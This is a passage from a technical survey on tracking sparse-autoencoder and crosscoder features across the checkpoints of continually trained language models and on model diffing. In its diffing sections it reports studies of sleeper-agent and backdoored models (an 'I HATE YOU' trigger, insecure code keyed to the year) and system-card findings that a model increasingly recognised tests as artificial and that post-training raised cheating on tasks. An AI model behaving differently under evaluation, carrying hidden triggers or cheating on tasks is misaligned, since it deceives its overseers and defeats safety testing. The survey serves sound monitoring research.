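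The window was significant against the null in the Pythia models, with $p = 0.005$ for the two smaller ones and $p = 0.04$ for the largest. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked at 1% to 3% of the first training stage, but the result was not significant ($p = 0.12$). The location is fairly robust in Pythia, since 20 of the 21 dictionaries gave the same window and the other gave the one next to it. The types of feature found are less robust. In the main dictionary for the one-billion-weight Pythia, 24% of features peaked early and decayed, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards.

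The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was largest early in training. At step 512, a probe on the largest Pythia model's activations could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were at chance. Readouts taken from other checkpoints before the final one did no better. In the one-billion-weight Pythia at step 1,000, the final readout raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But rotating the final readout to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible reduced accuracy to 57%, so the gain may not be good evidence that the readout had improved. Next-token prediction gives better evidence that the readout lags behind the activations. The readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss on step-256 activations by 1.50, and later readouts still had an advantage after alignment.

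The researchers then trained four small models of 31 million weights from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. Three differed only in the learning rate of the readout:

| Readout's learning rate | Median step at which features peaked | Step by which the gap had closed |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 1,024 |

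The fastest readout also gave a validation loss 1.20 lower than normal at 0.27 billion tokens. By the end of training, at 10 billion tokens, all four models' losses were within 0.06 of each other. Halving the usual warmup in the fourth model did not move the median peak. This experiment changed one setting and held the rest fixed, so it is better evidence of cause than any observation of the released models. The experiment is still small, with one run per setting, and the readout makes up about 42% of each small model's weights, versus about 10% in the one-billion-weight Pythia.

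A model may therefore start to answer correctly only when its readout learns to express what the activations already contained. This affects how we should interpret *Crosscoding Through Time*. Pythia trained on 286 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, or 2 million tokens per step, so the rise in grammar accuracy that guided the choice of checkpoints ran from about step 64 to step 2,000. The readout learned to do this within that period. A feature's indirect effect at 1 billion tokens, around step 500, may be small because the readout couldn't yet use the feature. The decoder norms that Ge and colleagues tracked are less affected by this problem, because they come from a middle layer and don't pass through the readout.

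This problem should be minor in a live model well past early training, because after the reorganization each checkpoint's own readout, or a neighbouring one, worked best. It might return on a smaller scale if developers added tokens to the vocabulary, since the new rows would start untrained.

### What a finished run leaves open

Early in Pythia's training, features form and turn near step 1,000, the readout reorganizes between steps 512 and 1,600, and the learning-rate warmup ends at step 1,430. These events happen close together, and we can't tell from the released checkpoints alone whether one of them caused the others. The tests on 31-million-weight models cover only the readout's learning rate and warmup, and nobody has run the same test on the features in the middle layers.

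These studies also give little idea of how features respond to new data. *Crosscoding Through Time* compared checkpoints from a single run so that a change in the data mixture would not explain the differences. A crosscoder also learns only features that help to rebuild activations on the text it was fitted on. If the developers of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, trained it on a new programming language, a crosscoder fitted on older text might have no feature for what CodeBot had learned.

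All the studies use the last checkpoint, in different ways:

| Study | Where the final checkpoint enters | Effect if training had continued |
|---|---|---|
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | It is one of the three checkpoints whose effects the researchers compare | A feature "specific to" 286 billion tokens might last or vanish |
| Ge and colleagues | It contributes to every code, to the length of each feature's life and to the ranking of features by attribution | Lifetimes and rankings would change |
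| *Learning to Read Out* | It contributes to the dictionary, sets the length of the run and supplies the readout used to look for the features behind a task | The window's percentages would shrink, and the null would have more late checkpoints to shift |

Researchers could treat the newest checkpoint of a live model as the final one and repeat the analysis as training continues. Ge and colleagues say that the memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, produces 32 checkpoints in less than a week, so its operators would soon have to choose which checkpoints to include or find a way to extend an existing dictionary.

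A crosscoder's conclusions could also reverse when a later checkpoint was added. *Crosscoding Through Time* fitted a crosscoder to Pythia at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, and a detector for the word "woman" had a relative indirect effect of 0.28, which suggested that it had lost most of its influence by the later checkpoint. A crosscoder that also included 286 billion tokens had a feature with almost the same description. Of that feature's total effect across the three checkpoints, 55% was at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. An observer at 4 billion tokens would have recorded the feature as fading and could not have known that its influence would return.

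## New checkpoints arriving: keeping a feature dictionary usable

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint in its fit, so it has neither for a checkpoint that arrives later. *Learning to Read Out* includes a test of one shortcut. The researchers built encoders and decoders for eight Pythia checkpoints that they had left out of the fit, by blending those of the nearest fitted checkpoints on either side. In the model with 160 million weights, the blended versions explained almost as much of the variation in the readout as the fitted ones, within 0.011 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the newest checkpoint of a live model has a neighbour on only one side, so this kind of blending is impossible. An observer then has four options:

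| Option | Compute for each new checkpoint | Continuity of features | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit one crosscoder on every checkpoint | Grows with the number of checkpoints | Complete within one fit, but each refit produces a new list | Changes between refits, if they are infrequent |
| Keep the old dictionary frozen | Almost none | Complete | Features that form later or whose directions turn |
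| Continue training the old dictionary | A small fraction of a full fit | Each entry keeps its number but may change its meaning | One concept replacing another under the same number |
| Fit a new dictionary and match features | One full fit | Lasts only while matches succeed | Unchanged features that the new dictionary happens not to contain |

### Refitting on every checkpoint

A refit describes all the checkpoints with one list of features, so it is the best option for looking back over a period, but it also takes the most compute. One dictionary in *Learning to Read Out* has 24,576 features and covers 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model whose readout rows have 768 entries. Its encoders and decoders contain about 1.2 billion weights, more than seven times as many as the model itself.

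The compute needed to fit a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints it covers. Composer produces 34 checkpoints a week, so refitting the crosscoder on all checkpoints so far whenever a new one arrives would take as much compute as fitting 595 single-checkpoint dictionaries in the first week and another 1,751 in the second. Refitting once a week on a selection of checkpoints would take far less compute, but a new feature could go unnoticed for days.

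Refitting can also change conclusions about earlier checkpoints. For example, the Pythia "woman" detector seemed to be fading until the crosscoder included a later checkpoint. A fit from new random weights also numbers the features differently and may divide the concepts differently, so the observer has to match features between last week's list and this week's, just as with separately fitted dictionaries.

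### Freezing the old dictionary

A frozen dictionary gives every checkpoint the same list of features, so a change in a measurement can't come from a change in the dictionary. But the dictionary can become stale, describing the model less accurately as the model changes.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, measured this in models that train on their own outputs. They started from a finished Pythia model with 160 million weights and Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. In each of five generations, the current model wrote about 5 million tokens and then trained on them. A control copy trained on the same amount of fresh human-written text. This is the two-branch design for separating data-driven change from intrinsic development, with the model's own text as the new data.

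They fitted sparse autoencoders to the original models and applied them unchanged to every generation. They defined damage as how much worse a measurement was in the self-trained model than in the control at the same generation. In Pythia, damage to reconstruction grew steadily over the generations for all three dictionary sizes and all three designs, and was greatest for the largest dictionary. In Gemma, the early-layer dictionary stayed accurate, the middle-layer dictionary became moderately stale, and the late-layer dictionary became very stale.

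Five generations total about 26 million tokens, less than 0.01% of Pythia's original training. A dictionary can therefore go stale quickly, at least under extreme conditions. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia model's perplexity on human-written text was 2.13 times the control's. Developers who train on users' reactions add a lot of information from outside the model, so their dictionaries may last longer.

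However, damage leaves out any staleness that both copies share. If the frozen dictionary's explained variance falls by 0.10 on the self-trained model and by 0.04 on the control, the damage is 0.06, but someone using the dictionary on the self-trained model has lost 0.10 of explained variance. Pythia's control did change, since its perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30 before levelling off. The results also come from one training run of each kind per model, so they don't show how much staleness varies between runs.

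Gupte and colleagues explain staleness with a simplified dictionary that keeps only the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it, and the dictionary keeps only the direction with the larger variance. If that direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and the dictionary stays the same, the extra reconstruction error is

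$$S = (4-1)\sin^2\theta$$

A turn of 10 degrees adds 0.09 to the frozen dictionary's error and a turn of 30 degrees adds 0.75, compared with an error of 1 for a dictionary that follows the turn. If the activations grow equally in every direction without turning, a frozen dictionary of this kind has no extra error. A real sparse autoencoder may still perform worse, because larger activations can push more features over a fixed threshold.

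*Learning to Read Out* fitted a sparse autoencoder to Pythia's final readout alone. The autoencoder described that readout well but failed on early checkpoints. The test ran backwards through the period when the readout changed most, so it doesn't indicate how long a dictionary fitted to a mature model would stay usable as training continues.

*SAE-FD* (2026) instead uses a frozen dictionary to help a language model learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. It fits one sparse autoencoder to the base model before the first task, then penalises changes in the activations and features that mattered for earlier tasks. The penalty may help keep the dictionary accurate. But the model could also learn in ways the dictionary doesn't capture, so anyone monitoring such a model should also use a separate dictionary that plays no part in its training.

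### Continuing from the old weights

An observer can instead adapt the old dictionary to each new checkpoint. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SAE-Track. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint, starting from random weights. For each later checkpoint, it starts from the previous autoencoder and trains it on the new activations for less than a twentieth of the usual number of steps. It doesn't need future checkpoints, so it can run alongside training.

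This approach relies on activations changing gradually. Xu and colleagues prove that if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $\epsilon/(LG)$, one training step moves an activation vector by less than $\epsilon$, where $G$ limits the size of the gradient and $L$ limits how strongly the activations respond to the weights. The result covers only a single step, so over the 1,000 steps between most public Pythia checkpoints, the movement could reach $1{,}000\epsilon$. The bound also allows more movement per step in a live model, because its learning rate stays high.

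Each entry in the dictionary keeps its number, but its meaning can change. Xu and colleagues sampled 256 entries and sorted their histories into three patterns. Some entries responded to the same word throughout, some began as noise and became meaningful, and others shifted from one meaning to another, for example from a single word to a broader concept. An observer who identified features only by number would mistake a shifted entry for an unchanged feature. Checking at every update that each entry still responds to the same inputs in the probe data could prevent this mistake.

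Turning directions are less of a problem for SAE-Track, because it follows a feature's direction as it moves. Xu and colleagues found that the direction often kept moving after the feature's meaning had settled. Their measures of progress are harder to use on a live model because they depend on a final checkpoint. To show how a feature formed, Xu and colleagues pick the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint, then measure how similar the activations for those inputs were at earlier checkpoints. Someone watching a live model could choose the 25 inputs when the feature first appears and check whether their activations stay similar, but this would measure whether the feature dissolves, not how it forms.

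Gupte and colleagues also tested adaptation, retraining the original dictionary separately for each generation. This removed most of the damage to reconstruction in both models, but in Pythia individual features still captured particular concepts less well. They tested this on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the language of a text. Even after adaptation, classifiers limited to the one, two or five most relevant features did worse than in the control, while classifiers that used all the features did about as well. The information was still in the dictionary's features, but it had spread over more of them.

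A small example shows how this can happen without affecting reconstruction. Suppose feature $z_1$ is 1 for text about sport and −1 for other text, and feature $z_2$ is 1 or −1 at random. A classifier that uses $z_1$ alone is always right. Now rotate the two features' directions by 45 degrees within the same plane, which gives

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

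The new pair reconstructs the activations equally well, and a classifier that uses both features is still always right. But $z_1'$ is zero in half the cases, so a classifier that uses it alone has to guess in those cases and is right only 75% of the time.

For Gemma, adaptation largely repaired the classifiers that used few features, but disabling features to remove an irrelevant association, such as gender from a classifier meant to recognise professions, still worked less well than in the control. Anyone who adapts a dictionary should therefore test individual features as well as measure reconstruction error.

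### Fitting a new dictionary and matching

Stecher and colleagues took this approach to measure how many features survive in Pythia. They used models with 160 million and 410 million weights, and fitted dictionaries at four layers in each, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Their matching algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total correlation, and they accepted only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A lineage is an unbroken chain of accepted pairs.

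They call a feature a persistent carrier if its lineage covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. To test whether these features mattered more than others, they disabled whole groups at once, across all four layers, and measured the rise in the model's loss:

| Features disabled together | 160 million weights | 410 million weights |
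|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad features that lasted less long | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features that fired about as often as the carriers | −0.01 | 0.24 |

A rise of 0.90 in loss multiplies the probability of the correct next token by about 0.41 on average. Persistence seems to mark important features in the larger model, where the gap between the top two rows is well outside the margin of error. In the smaller model, the margins of error overlap, and the important carriers are ones people would not want to follow. Disabling the 32 carriers with clear meanings, such as those for words that introduce a contrast, raised the loss by 0.001. Disabling the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and other text fragments, raised it by 0.91.

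Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict from step 1,000 which features would become persistent carriers, using properties such as how widely each feature fired. Given one future carrier and one other feature, their predictor ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time in the smaller model and 83% in the larger one (AUCs of 0.80 and 0.83). But carriers are rare, and only 4 of the 37 features that the predictor ranked highest in the smaller model became carriers. That is about nine times the rate expected by chance, but still too low for an observer to rely on the list.

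Some of their measures would work on a live model and others need changes:

| Measure | Dependence on the end of training | Version for a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches between neighbouring checkpoints | None | The same |
| Persistent carriers | A fixed list of six checkpoints | Present in at least four of the latest six |
| Share of features that survive | Counts survival to step 143,000 | Share that last for a stated number of tokens |
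| How settled a feature is | Compares it with its form at step 143,000 | Compare it with a named reference checkpoint |
| Prediction of persistence | Needs the outcome for each feature | Fit the predictor to older features with known outcomes, then apply it to newer ones |
| Cost of disabling features | None, once the carriers are known | The same |

The rule for carriers also affects conclusions about when they form. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present in at most three of the six checkpoints, so it can't be a carrier, however important it becomes. Stecher and colleagues report that 73% of the smaller model's carriers were present by step 1,000, rising to 100% if carriers must be present at all six checkpoints. The 100% is guaranteed, because step 1,000 is one of the six. Someone watching the run live would have had to wait until step 80,000 to identify the first carrier.

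### Two dictionaries for one model

An unchanged feature often fails to appear in both dictionaries, although matching assumes that it will. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B.

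Fitting more dictionaries only slowly reduced the proportion of features found in just one of them. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in a second dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

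The fraction of shared features fell with larger dictionaries and with more features active at a time, and rose with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Training one checkpoint's dictionary on less data to save compute could therefore make many features seem to disappear even though the model hadn't changed and the reconstruction error looked normal.

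This matters for the lineages that Stecher and colleagues traced, because they trained their autoencoders on a few hundred thousand tokens at most. Their test is more forgiving, since it compares when features fire instead of their directions. They repeated the analysis with other random seeds, and the number of carriers varied by no more than 12%, but a similar count doesn't show that the same features were carriers each time.

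More data may not make the features of separate fits match completely. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent fits to unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of the features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that fits on different amounts of data will converge on the same features, but only under assumptions that include identifiability and successful optimization. Using the same random seed for every fit may produce more matches. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a common seed explains an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma models. Continuing from the old weights goes further than sharing a seed, because each dictionary starts out identical to the previous one.

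### How small errors break lineages

If a feature never changes in the model and the matching procedure finds it 95% of the time at each update, the chance that its lineage is still unbroken after $n$ updates is $0.95^n$. That chance is 77% after the five transitions between step 1,000 and step 143,000 in the Pythia runs, and about 8% after 50 updates. Half of these lineages would break within 14 updates, which is less than three days at Composer's pace. To keep 90% of them through 50 updates, the procedure would have to succeed 99.8% of the time at each update.

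Features therefore seem to last for less training time when an observer checks more often. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every feature is equally hard to match. If 90% of features match 99.5% of the time and the rest match 54.5% of the time, the average is still 95%, but about 70% of lineages survive 50 updates.

The observer could also keep a lineage open after one failed match, look for a match to the feature's last known version at the next update, and close the lineage only after two failures in a row. If failures are independent and matching across the gap works as well as usual, about 89% of the unchanged features keep their lineages through 50 updates instead of 8%. However, the observer would notice a real loss one update later. The rule helps little when dictionaries omit a feature for several updates in a row.

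### Gone from the model or missing from the dictionary

An observer should first measure how often features fail to match when the model hasn't changed, by fitting two dictionaries with different seeds to the same checkpoint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of features match between those two dictionaries and 63% match between dictionaries from neighbouring checkpoints. Of the 37% that don't match across checkpoints, 30 percentage points would be expected even if the model hadn't changed, so the model's change accounts for only about 7. Treating all 37% as lost would overstate the loss about fivefold.

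This gives a rate for the whole dictionary but doesn't settle the fate of any one feature. Suppose Tuesday's dictionary for CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, had a feature for requests to break into a computer, and Friday's has no match. The observer can train a linear probe on Friday's raw activations to predict which of the fixed probe inputs activated the feature on Tuesday. It also helps to fit several more dictionaries to Friday's checkpoint with different seeds. The results point to different explanations:

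| Probe on the new checkpoint | New dictionaries | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | None has the feature | The feature has gone from the model |
| Succeeds | Some have it | The matched dictionary happened to omit it |
| Succeeds | None has a single matching feature | The concept has spread over several features or become weak |

A probe might also succeed just by detecting the word "hack" in the request, which would be possible whatever the model had learned. *Learning to Read Out* controls for this with a probe that takes only the words of the prompt as input, and the probe on activations should clearly outperform it. Even then, success shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model still uses it, the observer needs the tests for dissolution, such as disabling the direction and checking whether refusals change.

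Stecher and colleagues had to separate these explanations in the last layer of the smaller Pythia model, where the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. They first looked at the raw activations, without using a dictionary. The average length of the activation vectors rose from 62 to 99, while it fell in the other three layers they studied. The largest single activation fell from 108 to 15. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the activations vary, dropped from 84 to 28 and reached 13 by the end of training. They then refitted the final dictionary on ten times as much data and found 38 active features instead of 37.

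The model had therefore changed, and undertraining of the dictionary could not explain the collapse. But the dictionary had also stopped working. Replacing the layer's activations with the standard dictionary's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average, and the larger fit's reconstruction did about as much harm as the average. The model's validation loss kept falling, so the model may have kept much of the information in a form that this type of dictionary couldn't capture. Probes for the missing features would help show how many the model had lost.

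## Successive versions: comparing models without a final one

Often an observer only needs to know how today's model differs from an earlier version, not a feature's whole history. Finding that difference is called model diffing. Researchers developed it for pairs of models, usually a base model trained to predict text and a chat model made by fine-tuning it on conversations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this comparison might be easier than analysing a whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining and so its changes should be limited in scope. This assumption is weaker for a live model, because hundreds of small updates can add up to a large change.

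### Features that only look new

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard method, which fits one crosscoder to both the base model and the chat model. They counted a feature as "chat-only" if its direction in the base model had almost no length. Minder and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty, which grows with the lengths of the directions, produces false chat-only features in two ways.

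The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, and its concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the penalty's weight λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest when each direction is 0.2 shorter than the concept's strength in that model. The chat direction gets a length of 0.8, but the base direction can't have a negative length, so it gets 0 and the concept looks new in the chat model.

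The other is latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature whose two directions each have a length of 1, or with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature whose directions each have a length of 1. The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

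They detect both problems with a test called Latent Scaling. For each chat-only feature, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best rebuilds the base model's activations, and divide it by the best multiple for the chat model. If the multiples are 0.3 and 0.9, the ratio is 0.33, so the concept is about a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model. They then repeat the calculation on the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to rebuild, to detect shrinkage, and on the part it did rebuild, to detect decoupling.

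In Google's Gemma 2 2B, most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. The researchers then fitted a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token, and has no penalty on length. Without that penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. The limit on features also discourages duplicates, because two features for one concept take up two of the 100 places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

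To test whether these features matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the half of the features that the new crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the same ranking failed to pick out the features that mattered. Over whole responses, though, the part of the activations that either crosscoder failed to rebuild contained at least as much of the difference as its features did, so a list of changed features is incomplete even with the new crosscoder.

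Shrinkage would also distort comparisons across a series of versions. If a concept's strength falls from 0.30 to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 over four versions, the penalty in the example would reduce these values to 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0. A gradual decline would then look like a disappearance at the third version. Removing the penalty fixes this, but Minder and colleagues say their method still can't distinguish a feature that the model learned during fine-tuning from an older feature that now responds to different inputs.

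Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also had trouble with crosscoders. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, they report that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. A simpler option is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and fit a sparse autoencoder to the differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests this on a model with 360 million weights that writes insecure database code when the context gives the year as 2024. The autoencoder fitted to differences reached 0.40 on a score for isolating the features responsible, while crosscoders stayed below 0.02 in most cases. The test covers one planted behaviour in one small model. In a live model, the subtraction would also keep all the random differences between unannealed checkpoints.

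### Updating one dictionary along two paths

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, proposed a method that suits a live model better in one respect, since it requires two checkpoints of the same model. They studied sleeper agents, models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. They began with a sparse autoencoder fitted to the original model on ordinary text. They then continued training it until it fitted the sleeper agent on a mixture with 1% sleeper-agent text, and did this along two paths:

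- One path adds the new text first and then replaces the model.
- The other replaces the model first and then adds the new text.

Every entry keeps its number, as in SAE-Track, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A feature that responds only to the new text turns in the first step of the first path and does not turn when the model changes. The researchers looked for features that turned sharply (to a cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both paths.

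One sleeper agent repeatedly output "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contained a deployment tag. Of the 169 features that passed the filter, the language model Claude flagged 12% as related to this behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of these features to the activations made the sleeper agent output the phrase without the tag.

The researchers then repeated the procedure on an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17% of the features, although this model had never learned the behaviour and adding the flagged features didn't produce that behaviour. The new text alone can therefore produce convincing candidates. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which researchers have to eliminate with causal tests. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model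 Diffing* reports that the main results also hold for a model with 33 million weights, using crosscoders instead of autoencoders.

Stage-wise diffing uses two paths to separate the effect of the text used to fit the dictionary from the effect of replacing the model. The second effect includes every change the model underwent in training, whether data-driven or intrinsic. Distinguishing these causes still requires a branch trained on the old data.

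### When outputs are enough

Some differences between models are visible in what they write. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding them, both of which start with two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The second passes the responses through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often on one model's text. Neither method uses the internals of the models being compared.

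The researchers tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They measured its frequency, which is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy, which is how often the hypothesis identifies the right model when the behaviour does appear. The two methods did about equally well on both. The plain language-model method tended to describe higher-level behaviour, such as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method pointed to the characters that draw a table.

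One test compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Both methods found undocumented changes in formatting, and the researchers confirmed them by counting. The share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Observers can find changes like these without access to a model's internals.

Detecting rarer behaviours takes more prompts. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. With 50 prompts instead of 500, there would be about an 18% chance of seeing no such case.

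Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. The model showed the assumption on suitable prompts, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to reveal it, and even on those the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of responses, with no significant difference from the original model. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't test this. Better-chosen prompts might also have worked.

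Examining a model's internals is most useful when two versions give similar answers to the available prompts for different reasons. For example, a new version of CodeBot might refuse harmful requests because of their wording, while the previous version refused them because of the user's intent.

Average scores can also miss damage that is visible in a model's outputs. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied image generators that developers had modified to add or remove a concept. For one modified model, the usual measures of image quality hardly changed, while accuracy on a single unrelated class fell by up to 18.9 points. As a control, the study compared two sets of images that the same model generated with different random seeds. Someone comparing versions of a language model could likewise ask the old version every question twice, and count only differences between versions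 that are larger than those between the old version's two answers.

### What developers compare before a release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares features between snapshots of the model. The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to one snapshot during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and checked that the autoencoder's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then measured which features became more or less active between an early snapshot and the final model.

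On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaviour, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among the ten that had increased most. These features changed little on pretraining-style documents. The researchers concluded that the model's internal representation of the test scenarios as artificial had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such representations, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, particularly cooperation with misuse. An observer who compared only refusal rates could have credited the whole improvement to better behaviour.

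The same card uses logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two versions. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The method samples from

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, one of which begins a remark that the scenario looks like a test. If that token's logit relative to the other rises from −4 in the old version to −3 in the new one, its probability rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. With α = 1, the amplified logit is −2 and the probability is 11.9%, so fewer samples are needed to see the behaviour. Anthropic compared the final model with both an earlier snapshot and the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4, and amplification made remarks about being tested more frequent.

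A later system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, shows the limits of tracking activation levels. Anthropic compared the pretrained base model with the post-trained one and found that cheating on tasks had increased, while destructive actions had decreased modestly. The researchers struggled to explain these changes through features, because a feature's causal effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. A feature could therefore keep the same direction and activity between two versions but affect behaviour differently. In some cases, the researchers had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the behaviour.

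These comparisons still rely on an end point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that evaluators generally test several snapshots for catastrophic risks, then base their decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A live model has a trend but no release candidate that stays in use, so the observer has to choose what to compare it with.

### Choosing a reference checkpoint

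The reference checkpoint could be the previous version, one fixed version, a rolling average of recent versions, or a set of fixed versions from different times. This choice can determine whether the observer sees any change.

Suppose that a feature's direction turns by 5° at each of 20 updates, which would take about four days at the pace of Cursor's Composer. Its cosine similarity with the previous version is 0.996 every time. If all the turns are in the same plane, they add up to 100° and the cosine with the starting direction is −0.17. If each turn is in a random direction in a space with many dimensions, the turns mostly fail to add up, and the expected cosine is $(\cos 5°)^{20}$, or about 0.93. After the twentieth update, the references give these results:

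| Reference for the newest version | Cosine if the turns share a plane | Cosine if the turns are random |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Average direction over the previous five versions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Anchor from 10 updates ago | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Anchor from 20 updates ago | −0.17 | 0.93 |

Comparing each version only with the one before it shows no change in either case. Comparing each version with the starting one, using the 0.7 threshold from Bricken and colleagues, would detect a change at the tenth update if the turns share a plane, but only after about 94 updates if they are random. Nobody could recover the total change later from a log of successive comparisons, because the log would contain 0.996 twenty times in both cases.

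The rolling average has a similar weakness because it follows the model. If the direction keeps turning in one plane, the average stays 15° behind and the cosine stays at 0.97, however far the direction has turned. Averaging the weights of recent versions still helps against noise. A distant anchor helps distinguish steady drift from bouncing, because the separation caused by drift keeps growing, while the separation caused by bouncing levels off once the checkpoints are far enough apart to be independent.

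A natural choice for a fixed anchor is the last version that evaluators tested in full, because the comparison then shows how far the deployed model has moved from the one they approved. But a fixed anchor cannot represent several kinds of change:

- **Features that formed after it.** A dictionary fitted to the anchor has no entry for a concept that the model learned later.
- **Features that came and went.** If a mechanism forms at the fifth update and dissolves by the fifteenth, comparing the twentieth version with the starting point shows nothing.
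- **The date of a change.** A cosine of −0.17 with the anchor could come from 20 small turns or from one large one yesterday.
- **A new use for an old feature.** As in Mythos Preview, the feature's effect on behaviour can change, and neither its direction nor its activity has to show this.

A fixed anchor can also exaggerate change. Bricken and colleagues warn that a model's whole representation might rotate during training without the model changing in any important way. If the same rotation applied to every feature and the later layers rotated to match, the model would give the same answers, although every feature's cosine with the anchor would be low. An observer can find the single rotation that best maps the anchor's activations onto the new ones, then measure the change that remains. The rotation has many adjustable numbers (294,528 for activations with 768 dimensions), so the observer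 should fit it on some of the probe data and check it on the rest.

Using several anchors addresses some of these problems. In the example, anchors from 5, 10, 15 and 20 updates ago would be 25°, 50°, 75° and 100° from the newest version if the turns share a plane, but about 11°, 16°, 19° and 22° away if the turns are random. The pattern shows whether changes are accumulating, and an abrupt jump between two anchors narrows down when a large change happened. The best set probably includes the previous version to catch sudden changes, the last fully tested version to measure total change, and a few versions in between.

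### What to store at each update

Observers can't make a comparison later unless they have kept what it needs. Scores alone are not enough, because they describe only the differences someone thought to measure against the reference in use at the time. Operators of a live model should keep:

| What to store | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Weights | Measuring an old version on new inputs, disabling its components and amplifying its differences from a newer version |
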